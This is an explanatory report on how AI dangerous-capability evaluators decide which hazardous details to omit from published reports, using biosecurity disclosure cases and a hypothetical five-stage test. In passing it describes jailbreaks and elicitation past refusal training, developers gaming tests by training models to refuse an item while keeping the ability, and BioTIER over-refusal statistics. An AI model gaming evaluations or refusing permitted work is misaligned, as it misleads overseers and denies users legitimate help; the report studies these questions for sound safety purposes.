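# How AI evaluators decide which hazardous details to leave out of published reports

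## What an evaluation report contains and why parts are left out

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Many of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that act without human control. AI developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes, independent evaluators and academics run their own. Most of these groups publish an account of their findings. But a complete account of a biological weapons test would include questions about making such weapons and the model's best answers, so evaluators have to choose which details to publish.

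People outside the company have little evidence besides the evaluation report when they judge how risky a model is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, and argue that governments and outside researchers need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. They also complain that developers often omit basic facts about how they ran a test. A reader who finds a gap may therefore be unable to tell whether someone removed a dangerous detail or just never wrote it down.

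### Who tests and who publishes

The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed four kinds of test in an early account of its work. Automated question sets measure a model's knowledge broadly but not deeply. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from a model and break its safeguards. Human uplift evaluations compare what people accomplish with the model to what they accomplish with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations test systems that make plans and use software on their own.

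Developers publish their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, about sixteen of them on chemical and biological tests. What a report omits can change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now opens with a change log. Within a month of release, OpenAI had corrected some health-test scores, added examples of the model's reasoning, and removed a chart "to reduce confusion".

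Government institutes may publish much less. The AI Safety Institute reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but included none of the questions. What independent evaluators can publish depends on the terms they negotiate. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR received nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one report, which it could publish without their approval. Under another arrangement, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work. Academics mostly publish papers and test sets. For example, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions.

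### The parts of a full report

A full report would contain the research question, threat model, test items, grading rubric, elicitation methods, scores, transcripts and interpretation. Some of these are harmless in almost any form, but others rarely are.

The research question is what the evaluators set out to learn, for example whether a model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure as well as a trained virologist can. The threat model is the imagined path from the model to harm: who the attacker is, what they are trying to do, and at which step the model would help. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. A threat model this general reveals little, but it becomes more like a plan as the evaluator describes the steps more exactly.

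Test items are the questions or tasks, and the grading rubric is the marking scheme. The rubric for an open-ended question has to state what a correct answer contains, so publishing it can be more dangerous than publishing the question.

Elicitation means drawing out the model's best performance. Evaluators write careful prompts, give the model web search or other tools, add software that lets it work in steps (known as scaffolding), keep the best of several attempts, and try to get past its training to refuse. A reader who doesn't know how hard they tried can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a half-hearted test. But there are conflicting demands on how much of this a report should include. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls for a technical annex with prompts, scaffolding and scoring criteria for every evaluation, so that other developers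 can reproduce the work and auditors can check it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Both points apply to the same material, because instructions for getting the most out of a model in a test would also help someone who wants to misuse it.

Scores should include the average, the best run, some measure of uncertainty and, where possible, a comparison with human experts. The best run matters because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. Transcripts are the full record of what the model wrote and did. On a hazardous question, a top-scoring transcript contains a detailed, correct answer, so it is about the most dangerous part of the file to publish. McCaslin and colleagues ask for only one sample item and answer per test, and accept heavy redaction as long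 as readers can still see how difficult the task is.

The interpretation is the evaluators' judgment of what the scores mean. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It held this judgment with some uncertainty. To check such a conclusion, a reader needs to know which result would have changed it. In an invented example in the *STREAM* standard, evaluators commit in advance to treating a score below 60% as strong evidence that the capability is absent, and anything higher as a reason for more testing.

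Evaluators can disclose a good deal about a test without publishing its contents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial from an earlier Anthropic model report. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The summary explains how the trial was run and graded without revealing any step of the plans. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the parts of a report into tiers by how widely evaluators should share them (discussed in a later section).

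### Information hazards and attention hazards

The danger in publishing a detail is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms, including data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea that may be all a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others to work on it.

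An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Somebody who wants to do harm has to search through a vast number of options, and experts shorten that search when they discuss the most potent ones. A dangerous capability evaluation carries this risk because specialists have worked out which steps matter most and written questions about them. Even a list of the topics, without answers, would show where they think the difficulty lies.

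Withholding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that the secret is valuable, and that censored books often attract more readers. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

Bostrom's category is also wider than the one AI evaluators have in mind. It covers a firm losing intellectual property to a rival, and even embarrassment, so a company that withheld a result to protect its market position would be responding to an information hazard in his sense. McCaslin and colleagues give narrower examples: detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on accomplishing critical parts of an attack, or on specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. This report uses "information hazard" for information that could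 cause that kind of harm to the public.

### Other reasons for leaving things out

Evaluators leave out some details to protect the test itself. A test is contaminated when its questions enter a model's training data, because a right answer may then show only that the model has seen it before. Answers that leak onto the web cause similar trouble when a model can search during the test. The change log to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* discloses 11 unintended solutions of this kind in BrowseComp, a public test of web research unrelated to weapons. With the leaks removed, the model still solved 8 of the 11, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The effect was small, but Anthropic had to build a detection process and rerun the problems to measure it.

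A developer might also prepare a model for a test it knows about. The AI Safety Institute gave this kind of reason in February 2024, when it said that it kept details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It did not say who might manipulate the tests, but developers are the obvious candidates. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which rigged its diesel cars' emissions tests, as a warning to the AI industry. The institute's reason is about protecting the test, so it would apply equally to harmless questions.

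The institute also said that it would restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information when publishing results. Its own practice suggests that sensitivity was part of the reason it left details out. The same document describes a test for biased career advice in detail, including the imaginary teenager's favourite school subjects, but gives only a question count and two percentages for the microbiology test. Concern about manipulation alone would not easily explain such a large difference.

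Companies also leave out some details to protect trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists competitive advantage and intellectual property as the reasons for not disclosing the largest public datasets behind Anthropic's models. Secrecy also affects test results. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest scores, some of which rest on internal test software and proprietary methods.

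Evaluators may also be legally required to withhold details. When Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations, the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so they generated hundreds of artificial test cases from example prompts that the agency supplied. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a presidential memorandum that year had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, where information is secret by default.

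Export law also applies to unclassified material. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled information from WMDP before releasing it, and wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. This let anyone use the test, but it made the test a less direct measure of that knowledge. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, similarly cautions that the test does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or combine its knowledge across several steps.

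### Five ways of holding back

When evaluators leave out a detail without saying so, they avoid attracting interest in it, but readers cannot question a decision they do not know about. For example, the Future of Life Institute's comparison of uplift trials has an entry for Anthropic and "None" for six other developers. "None" could mean that a company ran no trial or that it ran one and did not disclose it.

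Redaction removes a passage and marks the gap. A good redaction also indicates what kind of material was removed and how much. In their model example, McCaslin and colleagues replace four steps of a procedure with a label giving the number of steps and an approximate length of 600 words. Under one grading criterion in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), companies earn credit for publishing their risk models with dangerous information redacted. One company scored 10% on this criterion because its safety framework did not describe risk modelling at all.

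Evaluators can anonymise a finding by publishing it without a key name. They might write "agent X" for a pathogen, or report that a model has an exploitable weakness without identifying the model. They can also delay publishing a detail. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators could share a specific vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

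Managed access gives the withheld material to vetted people under stated conditions. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu argued that legitimate researchers should have access to pathogen data, but that nobody should post it where no one can track who downloads it. Managed access can also work for test items if someone is willing to do the vetting.

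### One test item, several possible reasons

Suppose a biology test includes this question: "A procedure for stage A of preparing agent X fails with result R. What went wrong, and how would you fix it?" The published report gives the model's score on the test but leaves out the question. Any of the reasons in the table could explain the omission.

| Reason | Why the evaluator withholds the item | What might allow publication |
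|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | The answer is a little-known fix that would help someone make agent X | A version about a harmless agent |
| Attention hazard | The fix is in textbooks, but the item shows where experts expect amateurs to get stuck | Removing the agent and the stage |
| Contamination | Future models may train on the item and recall the answer | Retiring the item from use |
| Gaming | A developer could train its model to fail or refuse this item and leave the underlying ability in place | Retiring the item from use |
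| Trade secret | A contractor wrote the test and sells it | The contractor's consent |
| Classification or export law | The item contains information that the government controls | Official clearance |

The reason for leaving something out determines what a reader can fairly ask for. If the worry is contamination, the evaluator could show the test item privately to a sceptical scientist now and publish it once the test is out of use. A contractor's commercial interest is not a safety reason to keep the item from a regulator. If the answer would help someone make a weapon, it may still be too dangerous to publish a year later, and the reader has to settle for a substitute or for an attestation, a published statement by an independent party that has seen the material.

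There can also be several reasons for leaving out the same detail. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping private the data used to improve a model's biology scores because of misuse risks, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. Because it gives all three reasons in one sentence, it is hard to know whether any of them would be sufficient alone, or whether the data could be published if the proprietary concerns no longer applied.

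News coverage of the early nuclear evaluations left the same uncertainty. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings from the pilot "given the nature of this work". That could mean the findings were classified, they would have helped somebody build a weapon, or the company preferred to wait until the project ended. When, if ever, the public could see the findings would depend on which reason applied.

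## Tests for judging whether a detail is hazardous

Judging whether a test question is an information hazard is harder than looking up who owns it or whether the government classifies its contents, because the hazard depends on what a stranger might do with it. Most of the criteria come from biologists, who faced such decisions long before AI evaluators did. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, proposed a set of questions for scientists and journal reviewers, which are reproduced in its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, drew lessons from three disputed discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more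 than defenders. All three works are about research findings, so an evaluator has to adapt them to test questions, scores and transcripts.

### Severity of the harm

NSABB focused on threats to whole populations rather than to individuals, and it included crops, animals and the environment as well as people. Its questions cover how many of them the misuse might affect and whether a countermeasure exists.

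Two of the cases that Lewis and colleagues discuss differ mainly in severity. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the worst case was a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. In 2013, other researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because past weapons programmes had struggled to distribute even very lethal toxins. Lewis and colleagues concluded that publishing the mousepox work might need a stronger justification than publishing the toxin work.

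But severity alone does not determine whether to publish a detail. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm increases both the benefits and the dangers of disclosure. If a detail mostly helps defenders, a worse threat is a stronger reason to publish it. Some experts defended the mousepox paper on these grounds, arguing that it showed a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

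### How specific and usable the detail is

Almost any finding in the life sciences could eventually help someone do harm, so NSABB limited its concern to knowledge that others could "directly" misapply. It also asked how much skill and equipment they would need and how soon they could act.

Whether a detail is hazardous depends on who reads it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication helps readers most when they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it independently. They call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. An original scientific insight is most useful to highly capable people who came close to finding it themselves. Working code is more useful to less capable people, since an expert could write it from the paper.

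This makes transcripts hard to edit. Suppose a model solves a problem at stage A by reversing the order of two operations. One sentence saying so could be all an expert needs, while a beginner might need the full instructions. An evaluator who cuts only the instructions therefore protects the public from the beginner but not from the expert.

Evidence that a threat is real can make the threat worse. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences, and researchers sometimes find ways to fool it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) advises researchers to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, because showing that the weakness works in practice may add to the information hazard. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because a trial in which beginners completed stage A with a model's help is better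 evidence of a threat than a quiz score, but would also give an attacker more confidence.

### What the detail adds to public knowledge

Lewis and colleagues consider information high-risk only if it gives someone a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available. However, "already public" covers everything from a school textbook to one line in a forgotten thesis. They suggest considering who the likely attackers are. If the attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know an easily discovered fact, or soon will. If they are many and unsophisticated, most may never make even an easy discovery themselves, so publicising it could be risky.

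OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was a hard case. In February 2019 the company held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that the model was easy to replicate and withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe replied to this kind of argument that the most capable attackers are a poor guide to the rest. A state might be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but many other people could not, and even fewer could have come up with the paper's ideas themselves. They also argued that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, and ignore the possibility that somebody else will publish the same thing. If every group used that possibility as an excuse, all of them would publish.

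This is a good rule for a group of evaluators writing a shared policy. It is less convincing for one evaluator whose competitors have already published, since withholding then has a downside and may prevent very little. But the rule excludes only publications that might happen, so it doesn't cover a detail that is already in print, and the evaluator can check how easy that detail is to find.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

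Defenders benefit from a disclosure only if they did not already know the information and can understand it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that somebody must work on a solution, an effective solution must exist, and it must reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. A company can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, so computer security researchers tend to favour disclosure once the company has had time to act. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of replacing the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

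Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be more like the locks. They described criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a voice they recognise, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with misuse risks would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They did not count the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public accountability, so their conclusion covers only part of the decision whether to publish.

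An evaluation report can contain both fixable and unfixable details. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards resembles a software flaw, because the company may be able to block it for every user at once, but a correct answer about agent X can't be patched. Where the defenders are few and easy to identify, the evaluator can tell them privately, which weakens the security case for publishing.

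The botulinum case shows how this reasoning can go wrong. The discoverers withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin existed, but this also severely limited how many research groups could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that too much caution can hinder risk assessment. An AI evaluator could cause a similar problem by withholding the questions behind an alarming score, because outsiders could not then discover that the questions were too easy.

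### Whether release can be undone

An evaluator can publish a withheld passage later, but cannot recall it once it is out. Copies of published text also end up in AI models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the federal department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, acknowledges that keeping any public information out of training data is difficult.

A detail may also become more dangerous after publication. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a public genome becomes more hazardous once laboratories can cheaply build the organism from its sequence, and by then it is too late to withdraw the genome. They therefore recommend judging a detail's likely future hazard as well as its present one. AI evaluators would have to guess what later models could do with a passage, because a transcript that leaves out several difficult steps may be safe only until a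 model can supply them.

Withholding has irreversible effects too, since toxin researchers cannot recover the time they lost. A late attempt to suppress a detail can also publicise it, as happened with *Spycatcher*. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues want researchers to consider the hazard before they begin the work. An evaluator would then decide which kinds of answers can be published before running the test.

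### What readers could combine it with

Most attacks need several pieces of knowledge. NSABB asks whether a finding would have to be combined with other information to pose a threat, and whether that information is available. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the pieces that are hardest to find are the most hazardous. The hardest piece to find may be practical know-how that scientists rarely write down.

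In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. H5N1 was often fatal in people but did not spread reliably between them. Each mutation in the modified virus already existed in some natural strain, but no single strain had all of them. A reviewer who checked the mutations one at a time would have found nothing new, because the new and dangerous information was which ones to combine.

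The US advisory board recommended against publishing Fouchier's paper and a similar one from another laboratory. Opponents of publication worried that the sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging strain. Supporters wanted the people monitoring bird flu to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the attackers, since publishing helps people who would deliberately misuse the sequences, while secrecy makes a natural outbreak harder to detect.

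Suppose a model report names agent X and gives one overall score on a test. A separate paper by the contractor who wrote the test ranks its stages by difficulty but does not name the agent. A public leaderboard then shows a large improvement on stage A. Each document reveals little on its own, but a reader who has all three knows where experts expect people to struggle with agent X, and that the latest model might help with stage A.

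ISED tells evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the information they share. This standard is hard to meet because no one can read every related document or foresee future ones. Reviewing only the final report would also miss findings disclosed elsewhere. NSABB's list of other outlets includes seminars, conference posters, grant applications and project descriptions on university web pages.

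### Why an expected-value calculation does not settle it

After all these questions, NSABB asks whether the benefits of communicating the information outweigh the risks. The obvious way to answer is with an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. The argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing a detail adds some amount to the probability of a catastrophe.
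2. The catastrophe would have a cost, which can be put in money.
3. The expected cost of publishing is the added probability multiplied by that cost.
4. Publishing also has a benefit that can be put in money, such as the value of letting outsiders find mistakes in the test.
5. The evaluator should publish if the benefit is greater than the expected cost, and withhold the detail otherwise.

Weighing the expected cost of publishing a detail against the benefit is difficult mostly because the result depends on how much publishing raises the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the benefit of publishing is $100,000. If publishing adds 1 in 100 million to the probability, the expected cost is $10,000, and the evaluator should publish. If it adds 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million, and the evaluator should withhold the detail. The decision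 changes at an added probability of 1 in 10 million.

Nobody can tell these probabilities apart. Even the higher figure implies only one catastrophe per 100,000 similar disclosures on average, so there is no track record to estimate it from. Experts can give a number, but they cannot check whether it is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

Lewis and colleagues argue that this kind of uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. For example, an evaluator who thinks the two probabilities are equally likely to be right should expect a cost of about $5 million, nearly all of it from the higher one. But the same reasoning can justify withholding almost anything, because one person's extreme estimate can decide the outcome. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone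 adds $10 million to the expected cost.

The first premise also assumes that publishing can only make a catastrophe more likely. In the mousepox case, publishing may have made one less likely by prompting work on new drugs. An evaluator who doesn't know whether publishing raises or lowers the probability of a catastrophe can't usefully estimate the expected harm.

Even without estimating probabilities, an evaluator can sometimes compare two versions of a paragraph. If both give readers the same understanding of the test but only one names the agent, the evaluator can choose the one that leaves the name out. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of disclosure in this way, but the comparison does not help when the only way to reduce the risk is to make the report less informative.

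### Sorting details into categories

Evaluators therefore tend to ask what kind of detail they have. Two biologists whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a thousand may still agree that a passage explains how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Keim's slides on the advisory board's work, *Communication of Dual Use Research*, contrast systematic evaluation with "I'll know it when I see it". According to the slides, set tools would help scientists decide more consistently and show the public that scientists were taking the security concerns seriously.

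NSABB proposed seven categories of work that should be looked at more carefully, including work that makes a disease agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The board said that some work in these categories, such as routine laboratory techniques, would still be unlikely to cause concern, and that work outside all seven could be of concern. It admitted that the final judgment was subjective and would depend on the knowledge and experience of whoever made it.

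Lewis and colleagues are more sceptical of lists. US policy at the time applied to seven types of experiment on listed organisms, and they thought it was easy to imagine hazardous work that it would not cover. They think biology has no clear line between safe and dangerous information, so a list can prompt caution but people still need to use judgment.

The most detailed recent list for AI comes from SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Experts reviewed each prompt in three rounds and had to approve it by consensus. The team then used AI models to look for gaps in coverage, wrote more prompts to fill them, and put those through the same review.

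The prompts fall into three risk sets:

| Risk set | Prompts | What it contains | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as detailed help with evading DNA screening | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people testing safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Legitimate research methods that someone could misuse | Verified scientists |
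| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The first two sets make up the refusal set, which has 398 prompts. The third set tests whether models refuse too much. Ten of its 24 themes, such as the history of biological weapons programmes and the general principles of virology, are deliberately close to the boundary.

The most cautious models had trouble with that boundary. The model that refused the largest share of dangerous prompts, 96.4%, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and its unnecessary refusals clustered in the borderline themes. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' classifications involve subjective judgment about where risk begins, and that some borderline cases may remain. The experts agreed on the classifications, but nobody has tested whether the prompts they marked as dangerous would lead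 to more harm than the others.

### Can a refusal list decide what researchers print?

SecureBio also uses this list to decide what to withhold from its own reports. It treats material as an information hazard if the material falls within the BioTIER refusal set or if outside consultation suggests it is hazardous. The list was written to decide what a model should tell users, so applying it to publication is a new use.

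This test is worth trying because a published report and a public chatbot have roughly the same audience, which is anyone. If a model should not explain something to an anonymous user, it would be odd for the model's evaluator to publish the explanation. The list also existed before the test results, so an evaluator cannot quietly change it to hide an embarrassing result. The harmless set could also protect readers from excessive redaction. An evaluator who wanted to remove a general statement about virology would have to explain why, when the same organisation tells models to answer such questions.

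But the list classifies only requests, and a report contains other kinds of information. In their own paper, Marshall and colleagues print several sample prompts from the refusal set without answers, so they evidently consider the questions less dangerous than the replies. They do hide the name of one theme, which most of the 52 models they tested never refused. Publishing that name would be hazardous, even though it is not a biological secret, because it would tell a misuser which subject to ask about, and that information exists only because someone ran the test.

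A refusal list is likely to miss other hazards of this type, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the identity of the weakest model, or a method for getting better answers, because it was not built to cover them. It also covers only biology, though SecureBio plans to extend it to chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects, according to its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

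The list could also make evaluators withhold too much. The second risk set contains methods that legitimate scientists use, including general techniques for engineering viruses and measuring how much of a pathogen is present. Some of these are standard laboratory practice, so repeating them in a report may add nothing to public knowledge. A model refuses such questions partly because the user's identity is unknown and the model could give tailored advice in follow-up answers, which a report cannot do.

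Publishing a hazardous answer in an evaluation report may add risk even when anyone can get the same answer from a chatbot. Marshall and colleagues found that one widely available model answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the refusal set, but they counted only whether the model supplied the kind of information requested, not whether it was correct. A user who gets an answer from the chatbot may not know whether to trust it. If evaluators publish the same answer and report that experts gave it full marks, readers learn that it works.

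The *BioTIER* paper describes its scores as a measure of refusal policy and an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of real help to an attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report*, in which a developer reports its own result, also says the test measures refusals under one specified policy for general users. The refusal set therefore works best as a first check when deciding what to publish. Evaluators need a reason to print material inside it, but material outside it may still be hazardous.

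### What to do when the criteria give no clear answer

Categories leave some details undecided, and evaluators disagree about how to handle them. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, an evaluator shares information more widely only if highly confident that this will not create an information or attention hazard. ISED recommends that evaluators start by maximising transparency and then decide deliberately what to withhold.

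The difficulties above support the Forum's position. Publication is irreversible, no one can estimate how much it adds to the probability of a catastrophe, and the possible losses are much larger than the likely benefits of one more paragraph. The Forum thinks careless reporting could increase the risks that the tests are meant to study. Secrecy need not stop the research, because the Forum would still let evaluators share many details with trusted experts and government agencies.

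The weakness of this position is the phrase "high confidence". If nobody can distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million, it is hard to see how anyone could be highly confident about a borderline detail. The people deciding also have an interest in the answer, because the Forum's members are AI developers and a rule of withholding details when in doubt will sometimes spare them criticism.

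Canada's ISED argues that without clear reporting, readers cannot trust results, compare them or use them to make real decisions. Openness also lets other researchers find flaws in an evaluation and improve it. A government that relies on a flawed test may leave a dangerous model alone or restrict a harmless one. When openness is the default, evaluators must justify each omission, whereas the Forum's approach requires a justification for publishing.

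Evaluators who test whether a model can help make a weapon may often have to withhold details, even if such restrictions are rare across biology. Supporters of openness can cite NSABB, which wanted restrictions on scientific communication to be "the rare exception rather than the rule". But the board was writing about the life sciences as a whole, where most findings are harmless, and these tests concentrate on the small part that is harmful.

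The two positions are also closer in practice than their starting points suggest. The Forum recommends publishing the research question and the main findings in most cases. ISED tells evaluators of misuse to withhold from the public every feature of the metrics, protocol and test sets that "could assist malicious actors". That is a low threshold for withholding, since almost any detail could assist someone. Both would keep a working jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) out of a public report. They are more likely to differ over details such as the number of attempts a model had at each question, which readers need to interpret the score but no one can prove is safe to publish.

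Many AI developers have already accepted a form of transparency by default. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also agreed to give trusted parties, such as their home governments, more detailed information that they could not share publicly.

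There are two ways to read the exception. If any increase in risk is enough, a company could use it to omit nearly any detail of a weapons test. If the increase has to be out of proportion to the public benefit, the company must again compare quantities that nobody can measure. The exception also covers commercial secrets, so a company that relies on it has not necessarily claimed that the missing material is dangerous.

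## How much detail to publish, from a risk rating to an example task

An evaluator who cannot safely publish a whole test can still publish some information about it. A report's granularity, or how finely it breaks down its results, can range from a single risk rating for the model to a full transcript. More detail lets reviewers check more of the evaluator's work, but it can also help someone misuse the model.

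### What each level of detail gives away

An overall risk rating, such as "medium" or "high", lets a reviewer check whether the developer took the precautions its own policy requires at that level, but not whether the rating is right. Someone who wants to misuse the model learns little except that it might be worth trying.

A reviewer can use an aggregate score, such as 62% on a biology test, to compare the model with its predecessor, with human experts, or with a threshold the developer set in advance. The comparison needs a margin of error. Canada's ISED department gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better. Someone planning misuse can use the scores of several models to choose which to try first, but can't learn from them what to ask it.

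Scores by sub-field are more useful to both reviewers and misusers. If a developer calls a model low-risk because it does badly in virology, a reviewer can test that claim only if the report separates virology from the rest of biology. A misuser can use the same scores to choose a type of weapon from a sub-field where the model scores well.

Scores by task give a separate result for each kind of problem, each stage of a process or even each question. They help a reviewer tell whether a poor result comes from a real weakness or a few faulty questions, but they also show a misuser where to trust the model and where to get help elsewhere. The task names can be an attention hazard, though an evaluator can replace them with letters.

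A biologist can judge from one redacted example question whether the test measures practical skill or textbook recall, but has to trust that the other questions are similar. Someone who wants to misuse the example may be able to work out the redacted details. In the earlier question about a failed procedure, for instance, deleting the name of agent X would achieve little if a specialist could recognise the agent from result R.

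If the evaluator publishes a full item with its answer, a reviewer can work through the problem, look for mistakes in the answer and try the question on another model. A misuser can do the same, so evaluators often control who gets full items. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) describes two biology tests that received grants from a fund set up by AI developers and philanthropists. SecureBio offers its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions with original photographs and microscope images, to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats but had not released them at the time of the report because they still needed an information hazard review.

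A published transcript lets reviewers see whether the model reasoned its way to the answer, found it online or refused halfway through, and whether the grader marked it correctly. It also gives anyone planning misuse the answer and a prompt that works.

More detail is not always more dangerous, though. A redacted question about a harmless bacterium may give a misuser no help, while a table of scores for named tasks could show them which part of the problem to focus on. An evaluator could reasonably publish the question and withhold the table.

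### A test with five stages

Suppose a test has 20 questions on each of five stages of making agent X. A model scores 95% on stage A, 90% on stage B, 80% on stage C, 40% on stage D and 5% on stage E, so its average is 62%.

The model answers almost every question about stage A and almost none about stage E, but someone who sees only the average might think it is fairly good at everything. If an attacker has to complete all five stages, the 5% on stage E matters more than the 62% average.

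A rough calculation shows how much more. Imagine a person with no relevant skills who relies on the model for one answer at each stage. Treat the model's score at a stage as the chance that its answer there is right, and assume that the stages are independent. The chance of getting five right answers is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.05 ≈ 1.4%

A model that scored 62% at every stage would have the same average, but its chance of getting all five stages right would be 0.62⁵, or about 9.2%, nearly seven times the other model's. A reader who has only the average can't tell these two models apart. Neither chance is an estimate of real risk, because making a weapon is different from answering questions, and a person can fail to carry out a correct instruction.

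A regulator would also want the breakdown when the next model comes out. If the new model answers four more questions correctly, its average rises to 66%, a change well within the margin of error. But if all four are about stage E, its score there rises from 5% to 25%, and the chance in the calculation rises from 1.4% to almost 7%. The four extra correct answers could be luck, but a regulator who saw the breakdown would know to ask for more testing on stage E.

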